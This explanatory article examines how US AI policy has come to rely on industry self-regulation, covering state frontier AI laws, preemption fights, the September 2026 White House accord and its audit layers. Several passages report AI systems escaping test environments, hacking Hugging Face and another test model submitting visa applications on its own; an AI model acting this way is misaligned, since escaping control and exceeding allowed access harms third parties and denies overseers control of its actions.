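# Industry self-regulation in place of government AI oversight during the race with China

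## What industry self-regulation means and how US AI policy came to rely on it

Under industry self-regulation, companies write, apply and enforce their own rules, individually or together. In artificial intelligence (AI), this has mostly taken the form of published company policies, joint pledges and promises to governments. The United States, where most of the leading AI developers are based, has relied on such promises since 2023, and by early December 2026 Congress had not passed a general AI law. Supporters of this approach argue that legislation is too slow to keep up with the technology and that new rules would cause the country to lose its lead over China. Opponents argue that companies should not be the only judges of the dangers they create.

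### From company policy to government rule

Ways of governing an industry differ in who writes the rules, who checks that companies follow them and who can punish a breach. At one extreme, a single company does all three for itself. Wong's *Regulatory gaps and democratic oversight* gives the example of Google, which adopted seven principles for AI and promised to stay out of four areas of use. Google didn't need anyone else's agreement to make that promise or to withdraw it in 2025.

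In a more developed form of self-regulation, companies share a set of rules. In May 2024, around the time of a summit in Seoul, leading developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which each promised to publish a policy on severe risks from its models. These are voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law requires a company to make or keep. Some older industries have gone further and set up self-regulatory organisations, private bodies that make rules for their member companies and can discipline them.

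Under co-regulation, private bodies set or check the rules while a government approves, supervises or enforces them. The European Union's AI Act works partly this way. It places four broad duties on developers of the most powerful models (evaluation, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reporting, and cybersecurity) and leaves the detail to a Code of Practice, which outside experts drafted with contributions from companies and civil society groups. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still show that it meets the four duties in another way.

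At the far end, the government writes and enforces the rules. California's S.B. 53, passed in 2025, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, and the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. Even this law relies partly on self-regulation, because it requires large developers to publish a safety policy but lets them decide much of its content.

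### Complement or replacement

People who defend self-regulation may be making either of two claims. The more modest one is that company rules usefully complement law. Wong, a research assistant at the University of Toronto who was writing before the EU passed its AI Act, accepts this claim. She argues that company schemes can start quickly, cross borders and bring in technical knowledge that officials lack, but that elected governments still have to oversee the result. Few people in the debate would dispute those advantages.

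The ambitious claim is that company rules can replace law, either permanently or until the technology has settled or the United States has secured its position. The American dispute is about this claim, and evidence for the modest claim is not enough to support it. A company that publishes a careful safety policy and follows it through a year in which nothing tests it has shown that such policies are useful. Whether the policy can replace a law depends on whether the company still follows it when doing so would delay an important product and no outsider can force it to comply.

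### Frontier developers and safety frameworks

Most of the argument concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the frontier developers that train them. Because "most capable" is too vague for a law, legislators have usually defined these models by the amount of computation used in training. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington policy group, reports that the laws legislators in California, New York and Illinois have passed define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. The heavier duties in these laws apply only to "large" frontier developers, which in California and New York means companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue.

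The EU sets its threshold ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), cites May 2026 estimates from the research group Epoch AI that put three models above the American threshold and about fifteen more between the two. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, objects to relying on any threshold of this kind because a model can gain ability after its training ends. He argues that a capability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in one design may take only 10²⁴ in another that compensates by generating many candidate answers each time someone uses it.

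A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangers it tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. A typical framework names a few severe harms, such as help with making biological weapons or with large cyberattacks. It sets the level of ability at which a model would become dangerous and lists the safeguards the company will have in place before releasing a model at that level.

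Companies wrote safety frameworks before any law required them, and the laws have followed the companies' lead. CSIS compared six state bills with the EU code, the Seoul commitments and a proposal by the developer Anthropic. All nine texts call for developers to publish a safety framework and to assess and mitigate risks. Stricter proposals have been less successful. California's governor vetoed an earlier bill that would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and the newer state bills omit that requirement. Legislators in California and New York also removed mandatory outside evaluation from their bills before the final text, in New York after fierce opposition.

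Wong had warned of a similar outcome, in which rules that companies first wrote for their own purposes could become law and still reflect the companies' priorities. CSIS describes the process more favorably, saying that governments and companies shaped each other's ideas over several years. On either account, both camps now accept the safety framework itself but disagree about whether anyone outside the company should be able to enforce it.

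### Federal policy since 2023

The federal government began with voluntary commitments from seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, on matters such as safety testing and security. President Joe Biden's White House announced them on 21 July 2023. Stronger measures seemed plausible at the time, as OpenAI was openly asking the government to license powerful models.

On 30 October 2023 Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The state laws later used the same threshold. The reporting requirement gave officials no general power to stop a release. Any president can cancel a predecessor's executive order, and Donald Trump revoked this one on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office.

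His administration set out its approach in America's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, which opens with a call to remove "red tape and onerous regulation". The plan recommends that federal agencies consider a state's AI rules when they award AI-related funding, and limit funding where those rules might make that funding less effective. It also calls for the government to lead in evaluating frontier models for national security risks. CSIS finds the same goal in several of the state bills the administration opposes.

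The administration justifies light regulation by citing the race with China, a phrase that covers more than one contest. Often it refers to the lead, which is how long it would take the best Chinese models to match the best American ones. Concern about the lead grew in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong model reportedly trained for about $6 million, although the full cost of the work behind it seems to have been much higher. Others use the phrase for a contest over military advantage, or over whose chips and models the rest of the world will build on. The race argument holds that regulating AI at home would let a foreign rival overtake, so regulation must wait. This argument fits some of these contests better than others. A testing rule that delayed American models by some weeks would shorten the lead by that much, but CSIS suggests that national legislation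 could raise foreign trust in American technology, which would help American companies win customers abroad.

The administration came closest to changing course in the spring of 2026. In April, Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model reported to have found thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems on its own. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said officials were studying an order that would allow the release of models with serious security implications only "after they've been proven safe". The order that followed in June was voluntary and lets companies give the government access to their models before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests frontier models, also signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to its existing agreements with Anthropic and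 OpenAI.

On 12 June, however, the government issued an export control directive that cut off non-US citizens from Mythos and from Fable, another Anthropic model. The government has hard powers over frontier AI and is willing to use them at short notice, but there is no statute written for the purpose that would let developers know in advance when to expect such a step. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, cited the Fable episode when it argued for a federal law that would deal with these risks in a "transparent, legally sound, and democratically legitimate way". The next large step was another agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities.

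### The fight over preemption

Congress has passed no general AI law, but states have, and much of the federal debate has been about whether to preempt those laws, which means overriding them with a federal act on the same subject. If Congress preempted state laws on frontier AI without replacing them, developers would be left with their own policies and the general laws that apply to every business. If it replaced them with national duties, developers would still answer to a government. Proposals since 2025 have moved unevenly from the first approach towards the second.

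The earliest and bluntest attempt came in 2025, when Republicans tried to put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill. It would have stopped states from enforcing most rules that limit or regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. Its backers offered to cut it to five years, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Quinlan reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025) that Republican lawmakers were circulating new preemption language in November. This second attempt failed when congressional leaders left the language out of the annual defence bill.

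Trump then acted alone, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order directed the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, sought comment on a proposed statement that federal rules already override state AI laws where the two conflict.

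None of these measures is a statute, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, has contested each of them. Its director, Alan Butler, argues that a president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Butler is a party to the dispute, but his basic point is sound because an executive order can direct federal lawyers and money but cannot repeal a state law.

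The federal government may be able to influence state AI laws through pressure even where it lacks the authority to override them. xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI Act of 2024, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a milder law based on notice requirements. It is hard to say how much the lawsuits contributed, since Governor Jared Polis had voiced doubts about the original act when he signed it. The warning had little visible effect elsewhere. Six months after the order, states were increasingly regulating AI, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

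Proposals in Congress to preempt state AI laws began to include duties for developers. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have required large developers to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and hire licensed outside auditors. In return, it would have barred states for three years from specifically regulating the development of AI models, while letting them regulate how people sell and use AI. The Future of Privacy Forum doubts that this distinction would work in practice, because a state rule about chatbots might force a company to change how it trains the underlying model.

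Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the idea in the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced in July. The bill would stop states from placing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Congress did not take it up before the November elections. In September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) described a "relatively toothless" measure on electricity costs as the only plausible step by then.

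The debate over a federal AI law has changed since Democrats won both the House and the Senate in the elections. On 19 November, Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which the federal standard would be a minimum and states could keep laws that protect people more. The industry's allies would lose much of what they want from a federal law. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that a federal framework has to be a "unifying, preemptive statute" because a patchwork of state rules is costly and confusing. Floor preemption would leave that patchwork in place wherever states chose stricter rules.

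As of early December 2026, no federal statute overrides the state laws on frontier AI. The executive order remains in force, and the trade commission's statement is still a proposal. If the FRONTIER Act doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Leading Democrats are promising more than transparency. Chris Van Hollen, who is running to lead the party in the Senate, wants mandatory independent evaluation of the leading AI companies, as Giella reported in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader battle* (2026).

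Democrats lack the votes to pass most of what they want on their own. In a letter that Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026) released in November, the Colorado Democrat wrote that his party could hold as many as 56 Senate seats. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and Trump can veto any that pass.

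## The White House accord of September 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a voluntary agreement in which six technology companies promise to check the safety of their own AI models through four layers of controls and audits. President Trump and the companies' leaders signed it on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Basu (2026) writes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the signing made self-regulation Washington's formal response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far.

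Over the summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed tests in which their models got into outside systems, and several developers had begun calling for a slower pace. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The accord was signed five weeks before the midterm elections.

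Legislation was unlikely. Trump opposed it, and House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that consensus was "elusive" and that the technology had advanced beyond the ideas in an earlier House report, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump also justified leaving the job to the companies by saying that the models are complex and that it is "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into" them. He expected the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA to catch people who misused the technology. His reasoning is hard to reconcile with the document he had just signed, which relies on outsiders to examine how the companies control their models.

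The accord's name comes from "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. On the same day, he ordered federal agencies to write it in place of "artificial intelligence". Researchers usually reserve the term for systems far beyond human ability, but the accord covers the frontier models that companies are training and selling now.

### The four layers

The text fills one page, with the signatures on a second. Its first layer is internal controls. Companies should monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as their designers intend (alignment), during training and after release. The text mentions cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. Companies should also ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", a provision that responds directly to the summer's incidents. One such control might be software that monitors an AI agent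 during a test and cuts its connection if it strays outside the test environment.

The second layer is an internal team that checks whether the controls, monitoring and detection work and whether the company has fixed any problems. Its members are employees, so they depend on the managers whose work they check.

For the third layer, each company brings in an independent external auditor or evaluator. An auditor checks whether a company's safety controls exist and work, while an evaluator more often tests the model itself, for example by trying to get its help with a cyberattack. Under the accord, a company can choose either for the same task, assessing whether the controls are "operating as intended".

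Those three words limit what an audit can find, because the company decides what is intended. Suppose a developer monitors its agents for attempts to reach the internet but not for attempts to copy passwords. An auditor could confirm that the internet monitor works as designed, and the developer would pass. A stricter auditor might also object to the missing monitor, but the accord doesn't require auditors to assess that. It also doesn't settle how independent an auditor can be when the company under review chooses and pays it.

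The fourth layer is an independent committee of the company's board of directors. It oversees the staff who run the controls, receives reports from them and from the internal and external auditors, and makes sure the company deals with what they find. An internal team can therefore go to the committee if managers ignore it.

Public companies check their accounts through a similar chain of internal controls, internal auditors, an outside auditor and a board committee. But in the United States, securities law requires the outside audit, accountants work to common standards, and shareholders can read the auditor's opinion. The six AI companies have agreed only to hold regular meetings to draw up safety standards and best practices. Until they produce some, each auditor will have little besides a company's own plans to measure it against.

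None of the layers specifies when a company should delay or withhold a model, so the accord is less demanding in this respect than a typical safety framework. But it adds a requirement that someone check the safeguards, which many companies had promised only to apply.

### "Should", and the possibility of later laws

Press reports differ on how firmly the accord binds its signatories. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) uses "must" and "mandates", while Mascellino writes that companies "should" establish the layers. The weaker verb suits a voluntary document. Technical standards commonly use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, which a company may set aside if it has a reason. A recommendation can also apply more widely than a promise, since it describes what any company that trains frontier models ought to do,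 whether or not it signed.

The signatories use firmer language at the end, writing that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". The six companies have therefore promised to have controls and audits as well as recommending them, though the accord doesn't specify how good either has to be.

Just before this, the signatories write that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps" in law or regulation. They give no date and name no event that would trigger legislation. "These steps" are the four layers, so a law that only codified them would make the audits compulsory without setting how safe a model has to be. The sentence is still a useful concession to people who want a statute. Trump and the heads of the leading developers have signed a statement that a law might one day be reasonable, and they can no longer easily argue that audits and board oversight are unworkable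 in principle.

Little has been done to give the accord legal force. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* described the White House as weighing whether to make it legally binding, but Duball reported that Trump still opposed federal legislation and called the pact a stopgap.

### Who signed, and what they thought they had signed

Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of his rocket company SpaceX. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for the company. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was presenting new products at a company event that day.

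More than a dozen AI and technology chief executives attended the White House meeting, according to *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* (Gold and Talcott, 2026), so the six signatories were a minority of those present. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both develop AI models and both had joined the voluntary commitments of 2023. Every signatory is American, so Chinese developers will not have to spend any time or money the promises require. That matters to anyone who accepts the race argument, and it helps to explain why the promises are light.

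Trump called the accord "morally binding". A company that breaks a moral promise risks only its reputation and the president's goodwill, not the lawsuit it could face for breaking a contract. He also said the accord was "almost like a constitution, in a way", but the comparison is poor because a constitution sets up institutions with the power to enforce it. He was clearer about the principle behind the accord when he told reporters, "I think I'm seeing tremendous self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

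The people around Trump disagreed about how much the accord had settled. David Sacks, who advises him on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to the president's leadership. Basu took this to mean that Sacks considered the job done. Amodei, the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing down, called the pact only "a start". He told reporters that the technology has "very real risks" and that how to address them was "still under discussion".

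Zuckerberg also said "this is a start" and not "the only thing we will ever do", but he and Amodei may have meant different things. Zuckerberg talked about internal controls, layers of auditing and the need for public confidence, and more voluntary promises could supply all of these. Amodei was talking about risks for which he thought nobody had yet agreed on a mechanism. Sacks's reading supports the ambitious claim that company rules can replace law, while Amodei's is compatible with the modest claim that they are useful while something stronger is on the way. The text fits both readings, which probably made it easier to sign.

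### The Super Intelligence Force

At the signing Trump talked of a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise". On 4 October he instead announced a task force of government officials, the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defence, and Scott Kupor. The Force has no statutory authority, according to Stan's *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026), so it cannot order a company to do anything or fine one that refuses.

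*CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) explains that the administration launched the Force to put the accord into operation, but Trump also presented it as a way to "ensure US lead in AI", in the words of *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (Hindustan Times, 2026). These aims would conflict if an auditor found a fault that would take months to fix in a model that a company was about to release. The officials responsible for holding the company to its promise would then also have a reason to want the model released.

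The Force took its first action before its first formal meeting. After an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, it told AI companies to report any rogue behaviour by their products and to fix it at once. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called this a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the developers. The Force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". The warning carries no legal penalty, unlike the incident-reporting rule in California's S.B. 53.

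The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle the technology. If the count runs from that day, it ends around 12 February 2027. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, describes how the members divided the work. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run a working group on the accord. Michael is building a system through which companies will give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). The president's science advisers are to write a report on three areas of risk:

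- cybersecurity and critical infrastructure
- biosecurity and technologies with both civilian and military uses
- "model control and accountability"

According to the White House, participants did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting. Daws reports that Clayton may instead let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. That would go further than the accord, and it would be co-regulation if the government also had to approve the organisation's rules.

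### The deadlines of 3 December

The accord contained no dates. On 3 December 2026 the Force met representatives of the six companies, and the White House published a list of deadlines that evening. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) gives the list, which the table below arranges by layer.

| Layer of the accord | What each company committed to | Deadline |
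|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Internal controls | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Form a team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Hire an auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent committee to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

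Semafor, which first reported the deadlines, judged that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement", in a passage quoted by Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). That seems right, within limits, because a deadline lets outsiders see whether a company has broken its promise. From 1 January, a journalist or a member of Congress can ask each of the six companies to name its auditor, and a company that didn't answer would find it hard to explain why.

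Some commitments are firmer than others. The companies have to hire an auditor by the end of December but only "aim" to hold a board meeting by the end of January. The minimum standards are internal, so each company sets its own. Under this schedule, an auditor may start work a month before the company has any standards to audit. In that time it could review the roadmap or help write the standards, but if it helps write them, it will later be checking its own work.

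The auditors have no set date by which they must finish. The Force's 120 days will end less than two weeks after the last deadline, so the Force may well decide what role the government should have before any auditor has reported on whether the companies' own controls work.

### What the accord leaves out

Before the White House released the text, Johnson spoke of "consequences" for companies that fall short. The text contains none, so a company that hires no auditor does not lose a licence or pay a fine. Duball reported that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism either.

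The accord also names no enforcer. The Force comes closest, since it negotiated the deadlines and runs the working group, but it can only ask companies to comply. Some of its members have real powers in their other jobs. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, can bring cases against companies that deceive consumers, and a false public claim to have passed an audit might qualify. The government's sudden export directive against two Anthropic models in June also showed that it can hurt a developer when it wants to. A company might therefore keep its promises out of caution. But this pressure depends on who holds office and what they want from the industry, and the administration has close ties to some of the firms. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump.

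The accord also does not require the companies to publish audit findings. According to the text, the four layers will give the public confidence that the technology works as intended. But the auditors report to the board committee, which does not have to share what it learns with the public, the government or the other signatories. Of the five December commitments, the companies have to announce only the roadmap. A critical audit could stay inside the company that paid for it, and outsiders could not tell that company from one with a clean report.

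This matters more for a voluntary scheme than for a law. An inspector with legal powers can act on a confidential report, but when damage to reputation is the only sanction, a breach has to become known before the company faces any consequences.

### Government testing before release

The accord's auditors examine a company's controls, while a separate voluntary scheme lets the government examine the models. That scheme grew out of Trump's executive order of June 2026, which set a 30-day review window for the models most capable of cyberattacks but gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

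Officials spent two months turning the order into a working framework. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies agreed to the framework at a White House meeting in early August, eight weeks before the accord. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish the framework. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which models it covers or what thresholds it uses. Smaller developers, who were unhappy about the secrecy, cannot easily tell whether it will apply to them.

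The two schemes could support each other. An auditor might confirm that a company's monitoring works as designed, while government testers find that the model can do something the monitoring wasn't meant to catch. But none of the accord's four layers calls for companies to submit their models for government review or share their audit reports with the reviewing officials, so a company could leave the testing scheme without breaking the accord.

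## The case for letting AI companies regulate themselves

The White House accord continues an approach that American officials first applied to the internet in the 1990s and later to AI. Most of its written defences come from scholars at free-market think tanks, few of whom claim AI is harmless. An article in City Journal, the magazine of the Manhattan Institute, recommends self-regulation while granting that AI needs regulating. The race with China gives these writers another reason to want light rules, but their main arguments don't depend on it.

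### The internet precedent

In July 1997 President Bill Clinton's administration published the Framework for Global Electronic Commerce, a policy statement on online business. Telephone and broadcasting companies had developed under licences, price controls and equipment rules. The administration wanted to keep internet companies out of that system, and wrote that "governments should encourage industry self-regulation and private sector leadership where possible".

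Adam Thierer, then at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, traced the statement's influence in *U.S. Artificial Intelligence Governance in the Obama-Trump Years*. He argues that search engines, social media and smartphones were "born free" instead of "born in regulatory captivity". Officials relied on soft law, meaning guidance, codes of conduct and standards that create expectations but that nobody can directly enforce. Thierer describes how this approach carried over to AI, which depends on the same computers and networks as the internet, under both Barack Obama and Donald Trump. Obama said in 2016 that "a thousand flowers should bloom" early in a technology's development, although he expected the government to get more involved as the technology matured.

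Advocates see the growth of the American internet industry as proof that self-regulation worked. Critics answer that it left privacy unprotected. The Clinton administration trusted companies to protect their users' privacy and said it would reconsider if they failed. In 2000 the Federal Trade Commission surveyed websites that collected personal information. Only 20% of a random sample at least partly followed all four of the commission's basic practices: telling visitors what they collected, offering a choice, giving people access to their data and keeping it secure. A majority of the commissioners asked Congress for a privacy law, but Congress passed no general one in the next two decades.

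That history should worry anyone who supports voluntary AI rules as a first step towards legislation. The government had said it would reconsider, and its own consumer agency reported that companies were falling short, but by then a large industry could lobby against a law. Defenders of self-regulation can reply that a statute written for the websites of 1997 would have fitted smartphones badly and might have prevented some useful services. They may be right, but we can't infer from the industry's growth whether a modest privacy law would have slowed it.

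The internet companies also had more help from the law than the phrase "born free" suggests. Thierer himself describes a "co-regulatory approach" that mixed public and private oversight. In 1996 Congress passed Section 230, which protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. People who want AI companies to regulate themselves usually count on lawsuits to keep those companies careful, so their approach would give AI developers less legal protection than the internet companies got.

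### Who knows the models best

One argument for self-regulation is that AI companies know more about their systems than the government does. The City Journal article says bluntly that "no one in government" can or should try to work out how to regulate AI, so the companies causing the disruption will have to do it. A frontier developer has the training data, internal test results, records of what its models did and unreleased versions, while an official sees only what the developer chooses to share. When a model behaves oddly, the engineers who built it can design a new test that week, while an agency would first have to find out that something had happened.

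A milder Cato Institute commentary calls government institutions "poorly equipped to evaluate" risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control, but adds that complexity does not excuse inaction.

Even a developer that knows more about its systems than anyone else may miss a problem or choose not to disclose it. In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's test models escaped from a closed testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's account, the company learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face. California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in September and says it sent back mostly public information, blog posts and redacted documents.

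Defenders can fairly reply that officials would have been even further behind, since no government inspector would have noticed the agents before OpenAI did. That is a good reason not to have officials design a company's tests, but a poor reason to oppose a duty to report incidents or admit outside testers, because such duties put the developer's knowledge to use. Companies' greater knowledge supports leaving technical detail to them, but it doesn't make them the best judges of their own conduct.

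### Speed, and the cost of guessing early

Legal scholars, including Winter and Bullock in *Radical Optionality*, call technology outrunning the law the "pacing problem". Aram Gavoor, a law professor at George Washington University, describes a cycle in which regulatory text "ages faster than the technology it purports to discipline". Companies can move more quickly. A developer that finds a new danger in testing can rewrite its safety framework within weeks. Hemphill and Longstreet, in *How Private Governance Mitigates AI Risk*, a 2023 paper for the Center for Growth and Opportunity, count this speed among the main advantages of soft law.

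Governments have borrowed the method. Thierer recounts how the Department of Transportation numbered its guidance on driverless cars like software, reaching version 4.0 by January 2020. He thought the documents read like friendly advice. Compliance was voluntary, and developers could follow each new version without waiting for Congress.

The City Journal article presents it as reassuring that Congress waited 50 years after the Wright brothers' first flight to create the Federal Aviation Administration. The example is misleading, since Congress first regulated civil aviation in 1926, 23 years after that flight. Even a 50-year delay could support the opposite conclusion, since Congress may need to start early if legislation always takes decades.

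Advocates value speed partly because they expect early laws to be wrong. The state laws' threshold of 10²⁶ training operations is a guess about which models will be dangerous, and Ansari points out that newer designs may reach the same ability with far less training, which could make that guess wrong. A company can drop a poor measure once it notices the problem, but legislators usually need another vote, and by then some companies will have arranged their business around the old number and will lobby to keep it.

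Early rules can also protect the largest companies. The City Journal article warns of "regulatory capture" by those "with the deepest pockets". Much of the cost of compliance is the same for small and large companies. A $2 million audit would take 0.4% of the revenue of a company that earns $500 million a year and 20% of the revenue of one that earns $10 million. The revenue thresholds in California and New York, however, exempt small companies from the heavier duties.

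Voluntary schemes can favour large companies too. A small developer can read a statute, but not the government's unpublished testing framework. Juan Londoño, a Cato Institute policy analyst who generally favours light regulation, complained in a comment the institute circulated that the White House had overlooked a basic question: "What does this regulation aim to achieve?"

A company that can change its own rules within weeks can also weaken them that quickly. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, gives the example of Anthropic, which abandoned a safety guarantee for new models because it saw little sense in binding itself while competitors raced ahead. Advocates of self-regulation answer that a company should drop a rule that no longer fits. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to explain publicly what they changed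 and why. This lets outsiders object to a change but gives them no way to stop it.

Congress could avoid much of the pacing problem by setting broad duties and letting an agency fill in the detail, but *Governing AI Without Agencies* (Gavoor, 2026) argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made American agencies much weaker at this. Courts used to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, but now judges mostly decide for themselves what it means. Companies can challenge a rule when it first causes them concrete harm, and they have stronger procedural protections when an agency tries to punish them. An agency might spend a year writing a technical rule for AI and several more defending it in court. This is the best argument about speed that advocates of self-regulation have, at least in the United States, because it applies to flexible laws as well as rigid ones.

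The case for self-regulation leaves open how much harm might occur while everyone waits. Hemphill and Longstreet wrote in 2023 that no existing AI posed an existential threat, and that systems far beyond human ability were decades away, if they came at all. On that view, society could let companies experiment and correct the mistakes later. In October 2026, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Advocates of self-regulation may say that higher stakes also make a badly designed law more dangerous, since it could give false comfort or force companies to use the wrong test. But they can no longer assume, as the 2023 paper did, that any mistakes will be small enough to fix.

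### One set of rules for many countries

Hemphill and Longstreet also argue that soft law works well across borders because it isn't tied to a single jurisdiction. The Seoul commitments are a good example. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* lists signatories including Samsung and Naver from South Korea, the Technology Innovation Institute from Abu Dhabi, Elon Musk's xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Putting all of them under the same legal duty would have required a treaty.

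More such pledges followed in late 2026. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed President Emmanuel Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety in November and promised shutdown mechanisms. California's vetoed bill would have made a similar promise compulsory. In December, several leading developers agreed to the ten Dumfries House Principles, named after the Scottish house where King Charles III had hosted a meeting. The negotiations took two months, according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

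CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the Paris Call lacked a means of enforcement. Many governments seem to agree that pledges aren't enough. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that in September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and raised the possibility of an international oversight body. Hemphill and Longstreet concede that countries won't follow international standards that go against their economic, military or political interests.

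Laws can also reach foreign companies when the market they cover is large enough. The EU's AI Act applies to American companies that offer their models in Europe. Small countries don't have that power, and a treaty could take many years, so advocates have a reasonable case for pledges in the meantime. They have less reason to treat pledges as a substitute for the binding rules that many governments are requesting.

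### When Congress is deadlocked

The most practical argument for self-regulation is that nothing better can pass. Gavoor describes Congress as "slow and factional", presidential policy as changeable and state laws as a patchwork. He predicts that soft law, especially organised industry self-regulation, will be a primary means of governing AI in the near term. If he is right, it is unfair to compare the accord with a well-drafted federal statute, because no such statute is available. Londoño (2026), who wants a single federal law, still called the accord "in many ways a positive step" in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, while warning that it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

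State legislators dispute the claim that the alternative to self-regulation is no rules at all. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), issued on 3 September, the lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI called the summer's incidents a "warning shot" and said that companies' failure to control their models put essential systems at risk. Their laws already exist, so there would be no rules only if Congress or the courts removed those laws without replacing them, which is what supporters of the 2025 moratorium wanted.

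Advocates of a national approach reply that conflicting state rules are a poor substitute for one standard. Gavoor suggests that Congress could later write successful industry rules into law and override state requirements that conflict or go too far. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a plan for federal AI governance in June 2026. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) describes one developer's plan from that month, which would copy recent state laws into federal law before preempting the states. Deadlock can justify voluntary rules while no law can pass, but it is not a reason to vote against a law that could pass.

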